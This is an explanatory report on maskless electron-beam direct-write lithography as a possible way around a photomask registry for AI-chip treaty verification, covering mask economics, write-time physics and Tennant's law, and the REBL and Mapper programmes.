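# Maskless and direct-write electron-beam lithography as a way around photomask registries

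## What a photomask registry records and what direct writing leaves out

Electron-beam direct writing, also known as maskless lithography, uses a narrow beam of electrons to draw a chip's circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, following a data file. It doesn't need a photomask, the plate that carries the pattern in nearly all commercial production. In that process, a machine projects light onto the wafer from the photomask and prints the same image again and again. Photomasks could help countries verify a treaty that limits advanced AI, because they are normally needed to make the specialised chips that AI systems run on, and they are physical objects that inspectors could list and count.

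### Printing one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above. A chip factory, or fab, builds the stack on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and repeats much the same cycle for each layer.

The cycle starts with a coat of resist, a film that light changes chemically. The wafer then goes into an optical machine called a scanner. Light from the mask passes through optics that shrink the image, typically to a quarter of its size, and focus it on a rectangle of the wafer called the exposure field, which measures at most 26 by 33 mm on most current tools. The scanner prints one field, shifts the wafer and prints the next, until it has covered the whole wafer. A liquid developer then dissolves either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on the type, and leaves a stencil. The fab etches away the material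 under the gaps in the stencil, or for some layers implants atoms into it. It then strips off the remaining resist, deposits the next material, and begins again with fresh resist and a different mask. On an advanced chip, each new pattern has to line up with those below it to within a few nanometres. The unit of output is the wafer-layer, which is one patterned layer on one wafer.

The method is fast because one exposure prints a whole field, no matter how intricate the pattern is. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, a discussion among mask specialists, the lithographer Harry Levinson takes 800 square millimetres as the size of a large graphics processor, the type of chip that runs much AI work. The full field is 858 square millimetres, so one exposure prints one layer of one such processor with little room to spare. Only the mask carries the circuit pattern,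 so the same scanner can print a different chip with a different mask.

### Masks, mask sets and their cost

A mask, or reticle, is a quartz plate six inches square and about a quarter of an inch thick, according to Intel (2026), which makes its own. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) masks let light through in some places and block it in others. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) masks, used to make the most advanced chips, reflect light instead. The six-inch format will be around for some time, since TSMC (2026), the largest contract chipmaker, and the scanner maker ASML aim to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031.

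In its annual report for the year to October 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Photronics, a large independent mask maker, describes how a mask is made. The customer sends circuit data, which the mask maker converts into a pattern file. An electron-beam or laser system writes the pattern on a blank plate coated with resist. The mask maker then develops and etches the plate, checks it against the customer's data, repairs defects, cleans it, usually fits a thin protective film and ships it. Each layer of a chip has its own pattern, so masks are sold in sets containing all the masks a fab needs to print one chip design.

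Intel puts the number of masks for a leading-edge chip at more than 100. But Aki Fujimura, who heads the mask software company D2S, recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that counts passed 100 in some cases before EUV arrived and then fell. DUV scanners print features down to about 38 nm, the industry journalist LaPedus explains in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, and to print finer ones a fab must split one layer's pattern across two or more masks and expose them in turn. Counts fell because EUV can print the same layer with one mask. A fab without EUV scanners may need three or four masks for each of the finest layers, Fujimura adds, so its mask sets are larger.

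Even in an EUV process, most of the masks are probably DUV masks. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that Samsung uses 20 EUV layers in its 3 nm process and plans more than 30 at 1.4 nm (these names are generation labels and no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip). If a full set has about a hundred masks, EUV masks make up a fifth to a third of it.

Prices are harder to establish, because mask makers negotiate them privately. Baas's teaching slides, *Photomasks*, quote figures that AMD's technology chief gave in 2016: $2 million for a set at 28 nm, $4 million at 14 or 16 nm, and $8–10 million at 7 nm. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a design study for an AI chip, gives a later estimate of $2–3 million for 28 nm. That is a little surprising, since mask sets usually get cheaper as a process ages. Christopher Progler of Photronics says in Semiconductor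 Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* that 45 nm sets cost over a million dollars at launch and far less now. Both 28 nm figures are round numbers and only approximate. In the same discussion as Progler, Levinson puts a set for a highly complex logic chip on a current process at $10–20 million, compared with design costs that might reach hundreds of millions.

A mask set adds much less to the cost of each chip in a large production run than in a small one. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* gives the mask cost for its 28 nm chip as $250 per chip in a run of 10,000 and $2.50 in a run of a million. A $20 million mask set spread over 100,000 AI processors would add $200 to the cost of each, and those processors sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

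### The case for a registry

Under a treaty, a mask registry would record every mask or mask set that member countries' mask makers produce and their fabs hold. Inspectors could compare the registry with the masks they find in a fab, and compare those masks with the chips the fab makes.

No published treaty proposal appears to specify a photomask registry in detail or to discuss direct writing. The closest idea is in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which suggests that fab inspections could confirm a plant is "only manufacturing authorized chip designs". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), leaves its methods for monitoring chip production to an annex. The fairly good case for a registry therefore has to rest on what is known about the mask trade.

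A photomask registry relies on the fact that an optical scanner cannot print a layer of a chip without that layer's mask. Every optically printed copy of a chip therefore depends on the same set of masks or on duplicates of them. A fab that holds no masks for a given AI processor cannot print it optically, whatever other equipment it has.

Photomasks are also specific to a design. Photronics tells its investors that demand for masks depends mainly on design activity, and that higher chip sales need not bring higher mask sales. This mostly helps an inspector, because a new entry in the registry would signal a new or revised chip, which is what the inspector wants to know about. But the registry would show only what a fab can print, not whether a mask set had printed a hundred wafers or a hundred thousand. Inspectors would need another check to measure output.

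There are also few independent mask makers. Photronics names nine independent competitors, and some of that competition is in masks for display panels. Their supply chain is narrow too. Photronics buys its quartz blanks mainly from Japanese and South Korean suppliers, depends on a handful of equipment makers, and usually waits a year or longer for certain writing and inspection machines. An inspectorate could therefore check the blanks entering a mask shop against the masks and scrap leaving it.

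Chipmakers' own mask shops would be harder to inspect than independent ones. Intel runs mask operations in California and Oregon, and Photronics reports that the balance between in-house and independent production has shifted back and forth over the years. An independent shop's sale produces an order, an invoice and a delivery note, but a chipmaker can move a mask between its own buildings without leaving any record an outsider can see. A registry would therefore have to place inspectors or instruments inside the company.

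The high cost of masks helps a registry modestly. Buyers do not order a $10 million mask set casually, and a registration fee would be negligible by comparison. But masks add a few hundred dollars to the cost of each AI processor, which would not deter a government that wanted the chips.

Together, these facts make a list of masks nearly a list of printable chips. One difference between the two lists, unrelated to electron beams, is that a mask can carry several designs. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several pieces of silicon, accounts for this by multiplying a design's share of the mask by the total cost of the masks for all layers. The share is 1 for an ordinary product and smaller on a multi-project wafer, where several designs share the cost. A registry would need to record every design on a mask. This matters less for the largest AI processors, which leave no room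 for other designs in the exposure field, than for processors divided into smaller dies.

A registry would have to track copies, replacements and disposals of masks as well as their designs. Ezequiel Russell, who directs mask technology at the memory maker Micron, says in *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that EUV masks do not last as long as DUV ones. Micron also keeps duplicates so that its scanners can keep running while it cleans or inspects the originals, and each duplicate can print the same chips as the original. An owner could easily cheat by writing off a mask without destroying it.

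The hardest of these problems is interpretation. An inspector learns very little from an entry that reads "mask set 4,117, logic chip". *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a review of US export rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fabs had struggled to detect customers who misstated the performance of their designs. If a fab can misjudge a chip while working from the complete pattern data, inspectors with only a list certainly can. A useful registry would therefore need some access to the patterns, which mask makers receive in confidence. It would also need to work quickly, since the mask maker Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the data.

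These are all administrative problems, and a determined inspectorate could make progress on each because it can examine the physical photomask, which direct writing does not use.

### A pattern without a plate

A direct-write process changes only the exposure step; the fab still coats, develops, etches and strips. The scanner is replaced by a vacuum chamber with an electron source and lenses that focus the electrons to a very small spot. The tool moves this spot across the resist, turning the beam on only where the design file calls for exposure. The electrons alter the resist as light would.

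Direct writing uses an established technique. Mask makers already depend on electron beams, guided by a data file, to put the finest patterns on masks. A direct-write tool aims the beam at the wafer instead, so it needs no mask. Resolution is not the obstacle. LaPedus cites a commercial single-beam machine from the equipment maker Raith with a resolution below 5 nm, compared with 13 nm for the EUV scanners now in general use.

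Direct writing eliminates every event a photomask registry could record. The fab orders no masks, and no supplier sells blanks for them. No mask shop inspects or ships a plate, and no plate sits in storage between production runs for an inspector to find. The pattern is held in a file, which an operator can copy, alter or erase in minutes, and which can even change from one chip to the next. Multibeam, a Californian company that builds direct-write tools, lists among its markets secure chip identification, in which each chip on a wafer can carry its own mark. A rule that treats a design as a fixed object with a serial number is therefore poorly suited to direct writing.

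A fab could also combine the two methods on one chip. It could print most layers from registered masks and write a few with an electron beam, at least when the unregistered design shares its other layers with a permitted one. All of the fab's masks would then match the registry, even though some of its chips followed an unregistered design.

The mask maker Photronics warns its shareholders that other ways of transferring designs to wafers could "reduce or eliminate the need for photomasks". Dallas Innovates, a business news site, reports that SecureFoundry, a US firm, offers to pattern wafers with 65,000 parallel electron beams so that chip developers don't have to buy masks or wait for them.

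That offer makes commercial sense mostly for small customers. Levinson recalls a client whose own customer made chips for the military, and points out that upgrading the entire fleet of B-2 bombers, 19 aircraft by his count, takes 19 chips and some spares. Spreading the cost of a mask set over so few chips makes each one very expensive. An AI developer who wants 100,000 processors doesn't have that problem, and in an ordinary market would never consider direct writing. Under a registry, a country that used direct writing to escape the record would be paying for concealment, and might accept costs and delays that no business would tolerate.

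The value of a mask registry depends on two questions. The first is whether direct-write tools are fast enough to produce AI chips in numbers that would matter to a treaty. A single beam writes the pattern spot by spot, while a scanner exposes the whole field at once, and LaPedus gives slowness as the reason chipmakers keep single-beam tools out of mainstream volume production. Newer machines narrow the gap by running many beams in parallel. The second question is whether a fab that tried direct writing would be caught anyway, through the tools it had to acquire, the high-bandwidth memory it had to package beside its processors, or some other trace unrelated to masks.

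## Why writing a wafer with electrons is slow

An electron-beam tool has to deliver a certain amount of electric charge to every patch of resist it exposes, and a finely focused beam carries very little charge per second. Three quantities set the shortest possible time for one wafer-layer:

write time = dose × written area ÷ beam current

The dose is the charge the resist needs per unit area, in microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²). The written area is the area of the wafer that the beam exposes. The beam current is the charge that arrives each second, in microamperes (µA), or microcoulombs per second.

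### A worked example

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 100 µC/cm², the tool must deliver 707 × 0.5 × 100, or about 35,300 µC. A 1 µA beam takes 35,300 seconds, or 9.8 hours, to deliver that charge for one layer on one wafer. A hundred layers would occupy the tool for nearly six weeks.

These inputs are realistic. In *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (2013), Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner describe a mask writer that their company, IMS Nanofabrication, developed. Its maximum current is 1 µA, and they take 100 µC/cm² as the dose the finest mask patterns need. Single-beam mask writers of the time averaged about 0.1 µA.

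At 100 wafers per hour (wph), a common industrial target, the tool has 36 seconds for each wafer. Delivering 35,300 µC in that time takes 980 µA, or roughly one milliampere (mA), about a thousand times the current in the example. This assumes the beam writes for the full 36 seconds, with no time for loading the wafer, aligning it or turning the stage around. If those jobs take half the time, the current has to double to about 2 mA. Platzgummer and colleagues estimate that the tool needs more than 2 mA, which is close to this result.

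To reach it, they propose first shrinking the column, the stack of electron source and lenses that forms the beam, until 50 to 100 columns fit above one wafer and together deliver about 200 µA. They would then run 10 to 20 such tools side by side. The table gives only the writing time for the half-covered wafer in the example.

| Beam current | What could supply it | Time per wafer-layer | Wafers per hour |
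|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 µA | A single-beam mask writer of about 2013 | 4 days | 0.01 |
| 1 µA | One IMS column | 9.8 hours | 0.1 |
| 200 µA | 50 to 100 small columns above one wafer | 3 minutes | 20 |
| 1 mA | Five such tools | 35 seconds | 100 |
| 2 mA | Ten such tools | 18 seconds | 200 |

A government hiding its chip production could settle for much less than 100 wafers per hour, but 0.1 would be too slow, so it would need at least the throughput in the third row of the table.

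The written area varies a lot between layers. A fab can usually keep it to half the wafer or less by choosing whether the exposed or the unexposed resist washes away. Layers of small holes that connect one level of wiring to the next need much less, and so do layers of "cuts", where a scanner prints long parallel lines and the electron beam only breaks them at chosen points. Cuts cover about 5% of the wafer, according to a proposal that Platzgummer and colleagues cite, and at that coverage the 1 µA beam would finish in an hour.

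Throughput claims for direct writing therefore mean little unless the layer is stated. *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* (Lin, 2015) calculates more than 85 wph for writing holes with 108 columns of 1.5 µA each. The same total current, 162 µA, would give about 16 wph on the half-covered layer in the example.

### Why a single beam can't be much stronger

Electrons all carry negative charge, so they repel one another. When a beam contains more of them, they push each other sideways and change each other's speeds. The lenses can then no longer focus them to a single point, and the spot blurs. Engineers call this the space-charge limit.

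The amount of blur that is acceptable depends on the pattern. Ten nanometres of blur hardly affects a wire 200 nm wide, but it could merge neighbouring lines that are 15 nm apart. The finest layers therefore have to run at the lowest currents. Lin notes that the limit is looser on less critical layers, so the tool can write them faster.

Designers can reduce the repulsion by keeping the electrons farther apart or speeding them up. The IMS column does both by dividing its current among 262,144 beams and accelerating the electrons through 50,000 volts (50 keV), so that they spend less time near each other. Platzgummer and colleagues measured a total blur of about 5 nm and considered the contribution from repulsion very small. But all of the beams share one set of lenses and come close together on the way to the wafer. The designs in their survey aim for 1 to 4 µA per column, far below the 1,000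 µA that a single column would need to write 100 wafers per hour.

### Why the dose can't be much lower

A more sensitive resist would shorten the writing time without needing more current. One that needed 10 µC/cm² would cut the 9.8 hours to one. Sensitive resists exist, but they print fine patterns badly because of shot noise, the random variation in how many electrons land on a given spot.

If an average of *n* particles land on a spot, shot noise typically makes the actual number vary by the square root of *n*, so the relative variation is 1/√*n*. *Shot noise* (Mack, 2018) traces this rule to work on vacuum tubes a century earlier. A dose of 100 µC/cm² is about six electrons per square nanometre, so a square 10 nm on a side receives 620 electrons on average, give or take 25, or 4%. At 20 µC/cm² it receives 125, give or take 11, or 9%. This variation makes the edges of the printed lines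 ragged and occasionally stops a hole from opening.

Rare failures matter because a chip has so many features. In the model Mack describes, a process with a margin of five standard deviations loses one hole in 3.5 million, and one with a margin of six loses one in a billion. An advanced chip can have billions of holes, so even a failure rate of one in a billion might ruin it.

The dose therefore has to rise as features shrink. *A multibeam mask writer for nodes of 11nm or less* gives about 50 µC/cm² for a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 11 nm and about 100 µC/cm² for 6 nm. Both figures are for masks, on which features are four times as large as on the wafer, so a direct-write tool using similar electrons probably couldn't use much less, and could need more. IMS printed some of its sharpest test patterns in a resist that needs over 1,000 µC/cm², which at 1 µA would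 take four days per wafer-layer. Its engineers consider that resist useful only for tests.

### Tennant's law

Finer patterns slow a tool down twice, since they need a higher dose and a beam that carries less current. In the mid-1990s Donald Tennant surveyed a wide range of lithography methods and found a steep relation between resolution and speed, now known as Tennant's law:

throughput = *k* × *R*⁵

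Throughput here is the area written per second, *R* is the size of the smallest feature, and *k* is a constant that depends on the technology of the day. Halving the feature size makes writing 32 times slower.

Mack (2019) explains where the fifth power comes from in *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* Two of the five powers come from geometry. A direct-write tool fills the wafer pixel by pixel, and each pixel covers an area of *R*², so halving *R* quadruples the number of pixels.

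The other three powers come from shot noise. Each pixel sits above a cube of resist with volume *R*³, which Mack calls a voxel. To write a voxel, the electrons have to trigger enough chemical events inside it to change its solubility. The number of events has to be large enough that chance variation almost never leaves a voxel unwritten.

In Mack's example, a voxel fails if it receives fewer than half the average number of events, *N*, and no more than about one voxel in a billion may fail. One in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations below the average, and the standard deviation is √*N*. The condition is then

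*N* − 6√*N* = *N*/2

which gives √*N* = 12 and *N* = 144. Nothing in this calculation depends on the size of the voxel. A cube 10 nm across needs 144 events just as a cube 100 nm across does, but it has a thousandth of the volume, so the events have to be a thousand times as dense. With a beam of fixed intensity, the tool must stay on each pixel a thousand times as long.

The write-time formula leads to the same result. The area written per second is the current divided by the dose. At fixed intensity, a spot of width *R* carries a current proportional to *R*², and the dose is proportional to 1/*R*³, so the area written per second is proportional to *R*⁵.

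Tennant's data for 1995 give a *k* of about 4.3, with *R* in nanometres and area in square nanometres. At a resolution of 100 nm, that means writing 0.00043 cm² per second, or 19 days for a 300 mm wafer. At 20 nm, a wafer would take 163 years. These figures are for the single-beam tools of that time and are a poor guide to modern multi-beam machines. At 30 nm, a half-pitch that IMS printed in a practical resist, the 1995 constant gives 21 years per wafer, while the worked example gives 9.8 hours, which corresponds to a *k* nearly 20,000 times larger.

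The exponent is less certain than the derivation makes it look. By the cube rule, going from a half-pitch of 11 nm to 6 nm should raise the dose about sixfold, yet the dose in the mask-writing figures above only doubles. Mack's history of shot noise also mentions a case from 1988 in which the resist absorbs more strongly as features shrink, so the dose rises only as 1/*R*². Tennant's law is a good guide to the direction and rough steepness of the trade-off, but the write-time formula with a measured dose is more reliable for any particular tool.

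### Feeding the beams with data

A direct-write tool has to send the pattern of each layer to its beams as a stream of instructions. The amount of data is large but not extreme. A full exposure field of 858 mm² contains about 34 trillion squares 5 nm wide. Using one bit per square to turn the beam on or off takes 4.3 terabytes. Using four bits per square takes 17 terabytes and allows 16 levels of exposure, which the tool can use to place edges more finely than the 5 nm grid.

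The main difficulty is handling data fast enough, because each square on the wafer needs its own instruction at the moment the beam passes over it. Storage is less of a problem, since the same file can serve every field on the wafer. At 10 wafers per hour with 5 nm squares, the tool has to handle between 8 and 31 terabits per second, depending on the number of exposure levels. At 100 wafers per hour, it has to handle between 79 and 314. Using 1 nm squares with one bit each would require 196 terabits per second at only 10 wafers per hour, enough to fill nearly 20,000 optical fibres carrying 10 gigabits per second each.

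Klein and Platzgummer (2016), in *MBMW-101*, report that IMS's first generation of mask writers had a data path of 120 gigabits per second after a tenfold upgrade, which let them write a full mask in less than ten hours. The patterned part of a mask covers about 137 cm², a fifth of the area of a wafer, so a wafer could take as long as two days at the same pace, compared with the 9.8 hours allowed in the worked example. The data rate can therefore limit a tool's writing speed before the beam current does.

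Savari's *An Information Theoretic Perspective on E-beam Direct Write as Complementary Lithography* names two remedies, parallel channels and compression. Patterns of cuts compress especially well because cuts can occur only on the printed lines and at some distance from each other. With 10 nm squares, Savari finds that an image of cuts contains at most 0.076 bits per square, about a thirteenth of the uncompressed amount. But the beams still need the full sequence of on and off signals, so the tool has to decompress the data right beside them at the full rate.

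### Moving, heating and aligning the wafer

The beams in a column reach only a small part of the wafer at once, so a motorised stage has to move the wafer underneath them. The IMS machine writes stripes 82 µm wide as the stage moves at constant speed. One such column would need about 860 metres of stripes to cover a 300 mm wafer. To finish in 9.8 hours, the stage would have to move at 2.4 cm per second. To finish in 36 seconds, it would have to move at 24 metres per second and reverse direction about 3,700 times. Adding columns solves this problem, because with a hundred of them above the wafer, the stage travels less than nine metres.

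They do not reduce the heating of the wafer. At 50 keV, the charge in the worked example delivers about 1,800 joules, most of which passes through the resist into the silicon. If none of the heat escaped, the wafer would warm by nearly 20°C. Warming by one degree is enough to move the edge of an unclamped wafer by 400 nm relative to its centre. For the 7 nm generation, Lin assumes that layers printed by one machine must line up to within 1.5 nm.

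In practice, the chuck that holds the wafer conducts heat away and resists the expansion, and the tool can steer its beams to follow any remaining movement. Slower electrons also produce less heat. At 5 keV, the energy planned for the Dutch direct-write project Mapper, the same charge brings a tenth of the heat it would at 50 keV. But a tool that writes faster has less time to remove the heat.

Lin considers overlay, the alignment of each layer with those below, the hardest problem in advanced lithography. Direct writing has an advantage here because there is no mask to bend or introduce errors of its own, and software can reshape the pattern to fit a distorted wafer. In Lin's example, simple corrections left errors of up to 3 nm, and adding twelve more complex terms reduced them to 1 nm. However, measuring the wafer before writing takes time, and the wafer and the columns can drift during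 a long exposure.

### How scanners avoid the problem

Scanners do the same job in seconds. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists 295 wafers per hour (wph), or 12 seconds per wafer-layer, for a DUV immersion machine, which holds water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, its latest immersion machines have exceeded 6,000 wafers in a day, or 250 an hour around the clock. For EUV, ASML reports 220 wph for the NXE:3800E, its current mainstream model, and 175 wph for the EXE:5200B, which prints finer features. At 220 wph, one scanner matches the throughput of more than 2,000 electron-beam columns running at 1 µA each.

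Mack gives two reasons why optical lithography did not follow Tennant's law for so long. First, an immersion scanner can print around 100 billion pixels at once, several hundred thousand times the number of beams in the IMS column. Second, DUV sources supply so many photons that shot noise did not set the dose, which let chipmakers shrink features without slowing the scanner.

EUV keeps the first advantage but has partly lost the second. Its photons carry about 14 times as much energy as DUV photons, so a given dose contains fewer of them, and for years the sources were weak. Semiconductor Engineering's *Does Tennant's Law apply to Optical Lithography?* concludes that EUV obeys the law, because the dose needed for lines of a given smoothness again rises as 1/*R*³. Mack estimates that keeping the same throughput when features shrink to 0.7 of their size takes three times the source power.

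ASML has largely managed to supply that power. Its first EUV prototype, in 2010, had a one-watt source, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. CGTN (2026) reports an increase from 600 watts to 1,000, which should allow about 330 wph by 2030. The dose also rose over roughly the same period. Mack puts the early target at 5 millijoules per square centimetre, while ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* quotes throughput at a dose of 50. Because source power grew several hundredfold and the dose only tenfold, plenty of the added power was left to increase throughput.

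The trade-off persists in the newest machines. The EXE:5200B is slower than the NXE:3800E and prints only half a normal field at a time. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists the EXE:5200B at 135 wafers per hour when it has to stitch two halves together for a large chip. This speed probably applies to the biggest AI processors, and it is still more than a thousand times that of the 1 µA column.

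Electron-beam designers can't follow ASML's route of using a brighter source, at least not within one column. Electrons repel each other, so a higher beam current blurs the image. Brighter light doesn't cause this blur because photons don't repel each other.

### What more beams can change

Dividing the work among many beams helps most with the limit on current, provided the beams run in separate columns. Two hundred columns of 1 µA, far enough apart not to disturb each other, write two hundred times as fast as one. Adding beams within a column raises the usable current less, because their electrons still repel each other in the shared lenses, but it reduces the work each beam has to do and makes the tool more tolerant of faults. In the IMS machine, up to 16 beams contribute to each point, so a few failed beams have little effect.

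Adding beams doesn't change the total data rate or the total heat, although each data channel can run more slowly. In *MAPPER*, Slot, Wieland and colleagues planned to combine 13,000 beams with optical data links from the telecommunications industry. Every extra column also has to match its neighbours in position, focus and current, or the pattern will break where their stripes meet.

Adding beams does not change the shot noise, since a voxel needs its 144 events however many beams supply them. Mack stresses that the law applies to multi-beam tools too. Even if the number of beams rises fast enough to cancel the two powers due to pixel count, the three due to shot noise remain, so each halving of feature size makes the tool eight times slower unless the beams become more intense.

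*Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) reports that IMS's latest machine, with 590,000 beams, writes the most advanced masks more than ten times as fast as single-beam tools. A ten-hour write time is acceptable for a mask because it is written only once and then prints thousands of wafers, whereas a direct-write tool has to write the pattern again on every wafer. Platzgummer and colleagues judged 100 wafers per hour technically possible but "a great challenge" that would require compact columns and heavy investment in the data path.

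## REBL and Mapper: two attempts at maskless volume production

Two companies tried to build direct-write tools for volume chipmaking. KLA-Tencor, a Californian maker of chip inspection equipment, developed Reflective Electron Beam Lithography (REBL) with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mapper Lithography, from Delft in the Netherlands, planned a machine with 13,000 beams and had TSMC as its first customer. *New advances with REBL for maskless high-throughput EBDW lithography*, a 2011 paper by Petric, Bevis and colleagues on the REBL team, lists three main programmes for maskless electron-beam writing: REBL, Mapper's, and one at IMS, which later sold mask writers.

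KLA-Tencor reportedly gave up on REBL around 2014, and Mapper went bankrupt in 2018. Mapper's first product had a stated speed of one wafer per hour, about three hundred times slower than a modern immersion scanner.

### What DARPA wanted

The military needs few copies of each chip, often for decades-old equipment, so masks make each copy very expensive. DARPA responded with a programme called Maskless Direct-Write Nanolithography for Defense Applications, or Maskless Nanowriter. According to *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), part of DARPA's annual budget request, the programme's tool would meet the Defense Department's need for "affordable, high performance, low volume" circuits and commercial customers' need for specialised ones. DARPA meant to place tools in commercial fabs and in the Trusted Foundry, the Pentagon's scheme for having sensitive chips made in vetted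 plants.

Secrecy was part of the appeal. Roll Call (2011), a newspaper that covers Congress, quotes DARPA's director, Regina Dugan, saying the tool would allow "tight control over wafer writing" and so improve security. Another DARPA official told the paper that one wafer could carry ten different circuits without ten mask sets. Defense Update's *DARPA's NanoWriter Could Bring Small-Lot, Custom ASICs Production to Reality* gives the aim as bringing the cost benefits of mass production to "quantities of one wafer".

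A government that wanted to keep chips off a mask registry would want much the same thing, a tool inside its own guarded plant with no outside mask shop involved, but it would need far more wafers than DARPA did. KLA-Tencor, which paid half the cost of the programme, also needed a faster tool because it hoped to sell REBL to ordinary chipmakers.

### A million pixels that reflect electrons

REBL formed its pattern with a chip called the digital pattern generator. Burn Lin, then a vice-president for research at TSMC, describes the process in SPIE's *Multiple-electron-beam direct-write comes of age*. An electron gun at the side of the column sends in a broad beam, which the optics direct straight at the chip and slow to very low energy. Small metal pads cover the chip's surface, one for each pixel. A pad at about −2 volts repels the electrons back through the optics to the wafer, while a pad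 at close to zero volts absorbs them. Changing the voltages changes the pattern that reaches the resist.

The chip had more than a million of these pixels. In *REBL*, Petric, Bevis and colleagues compare it to the chip in a projection television, whose tiny mirrors each turn one dot of light on or off.

The designers put a microscopic lens over every pad because the electric field of a bare pad disturbs its neighbours. imec, a Belgian research centre, made the lens array. *Imec reports customized lenslet array for KLA-Tencor's advanced e-beam tool* (2012) describes holes 4 µm deep, 1.4 µm wide and 200 nm apart, each with four ring-shaped electrodes that focus the electrons. According to Petric and colleagues, the lenses stop neighbouring pixels from interfering and increase the contrast between "on" and "off".

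The chip also removed the need for a million separate data lines, because the circuits under its pads passed the pattern along from row to row. The pattern moved at the same pace as the wafer, so the image stayed still relative to the resist. Each point on the wafer received its dose from many pixels in turn, so one dead pixel made little difference, and the tool could vary the dose by using more or fewer pixels.

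KLA-Tencor first chose a rotary stage, a turntable that carried several wafers past the column and could spin at constant speed without reversing. The company later changed the design, and by 2012 Petric and colleagues planned to use a linear stage with several smaller columns above each wafer. In the version Lin describes, each column is 10 cm wide and a machine can hold up to 36.

### What REBL printed

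DARPA's contract called for 5 to 7 wafers per hour at a half-pitch of 45 nm. KLA-Tencor's engineers did not think that would be enough to sell the machine. Petric and colleagues wrote in 2012 that a commercial version would have to work in volume production at 16 nm, and *Reflective electron-beam lithography performance for the 10nm logic node* (Freed, Gubiotti and colleagues, 2012) gave the goal as 100 wafers per hour.

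By Tennant's law, the new goal required an improvement of roughly 3,000 times. Under that law throughput scales with the fifth power of resolution, so going from 45 nm to 16 nm makes a tool about 176 times slower, and the throughput target had also risen 14- to 20-fold. The fifth power may overstate the penalty somewhat. Using 36 columns would supply a factor of 36.

In fiscal 2012, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), the REBL team printed complex patterns at a resolution of 75 nm with a current of 0.2 µA on the wafer. The pattern chip reflected more than half of the electrons, as intended. In fiscal 2013, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), the team raised the current to 1.06 µA but reported coarser lines of 200 nm, with a blur of 40 nm.

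These currents were much too low for the contract target. If the resist needs 30 µC/cm², the dose Mapper assumed for 45 nm features, and the pattern covers half the wafer, writing five wafers per hour takes about 15 µA. The 75 nm patterns used about a seventieth of that current. Even the 200 nm lines, more than four times as coarse as the target, used only a fourteenth. A sparse layer would need less current, but generally still more than these tests used.

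DARPA's target for 2013 was more modest: one wafer-layer per hour from each column, at a current of 0.7 to 4.2 µA. The throughput confirms that microamperes are the right unit. In an hour, those currents can expose half of a wafer at doses between 7 and 43 µC/cm², a believable range for sensitive resists. The same figures in milliamperes would be enough for about a thousand wafers per hour. (The 2013 document also credits the design with 11 wafer-layers per hour per column, which may be a misprint.)

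The plan for fiscal 2013 was to demonstrate that speed on at least three patterns from an industrial partner, with a half-pitch of about 32 nm. The following year's list of accomplishments includes a new column, a pattern chip that passed its electrical tests, and a magnetic lens whose field should give a blur of 15 nm at 2.5 µA, but no demonstration of wafer printing at the target speed.

Much of the delay came from the pattern chip. Petric and colleagues admitted in 2010 that a good electron mirror had been harder to make than they expected, and in 2012 they still described joining the lenses to the electronics as very difficult. DARPA reports that the team eventually found a way to make both in one place, which it hoped would remove several causes of failure.

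### How REBL ended

In April 2013 DARPA still planned a successor programme, RESOLVE, and asked for $15 million for it. The programme would ship an early REBL machine to the Trusted Foundry in fiscal 2014 and develop a cluster of six columns. By March 2014 the agency had dropped the plan, giving "elimination of maskless nano-writer follow-on" as one reason for a smaller 2015 budget. The programmes listed for 2014 account for that year's entire project budget and don't include RESOLVE, so it probably never received any money.

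KLA-Tencor left at about the same time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-beam Sees The Light* cites multiple sources who said the company was abandoning direct writing to focus on inspection and measurement. KLA-Tencor declined to comment. The article says the company had an early working tool and "impressive results" at a recent conference, and puts DARPA's spending at over $100 million. That total is plausible, since the budget documents show about $83 million for fiscal 2010 to 2013 alone.

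REBL's failure is fairly strong evidence that direct writing is hard to develop. A well-funded team with long experience in electron optics and help from TSMC and imec worked on it for years and never reported printing its target features at anything near the target current. The failure is weaker evidence about what a longer programme could do, because funding ended soon after the team had a working pattern chip.

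### Mapper's light-switched beams

Mapper began earlier than REBL and lasted longer. Prog.World's *Mapper – ours, or another technology for electron-multi-beam lithography*, an unsigned technical history, traces it to work that Pieter Kruit started at Delft University of Technology in 1998. The company followed in 2000. Its founders expected to compete on price, and wrote in the Dutch engineering magazine Mikroniek (2009) that any technology that replaced optical lithography would do so mainly "for cost reasons".

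Slot and colleagues explain that Mapper's column uses a lens to straighten the wide beam from a single electron source and a plate with 13,000 holes to divide it. Each of the resulting beams then passes through its own row of tiny lenses etched in silicon. The beams never pass through a common point, where repulsion between their electrons would blur them most.

Partway down the column, each beam passes an electrode that can push it aside. A light detector beside the electrode controls it. When light arrives, the detector removes the electrode's voltage, and the beam travels straight through a hole in the plate below to the wafer. Without light, the electrode bends the beam into the solid part of the plate, which stops it. The machine therefore sends the chip pattern to the beams as 13,000 streams of light pulses.

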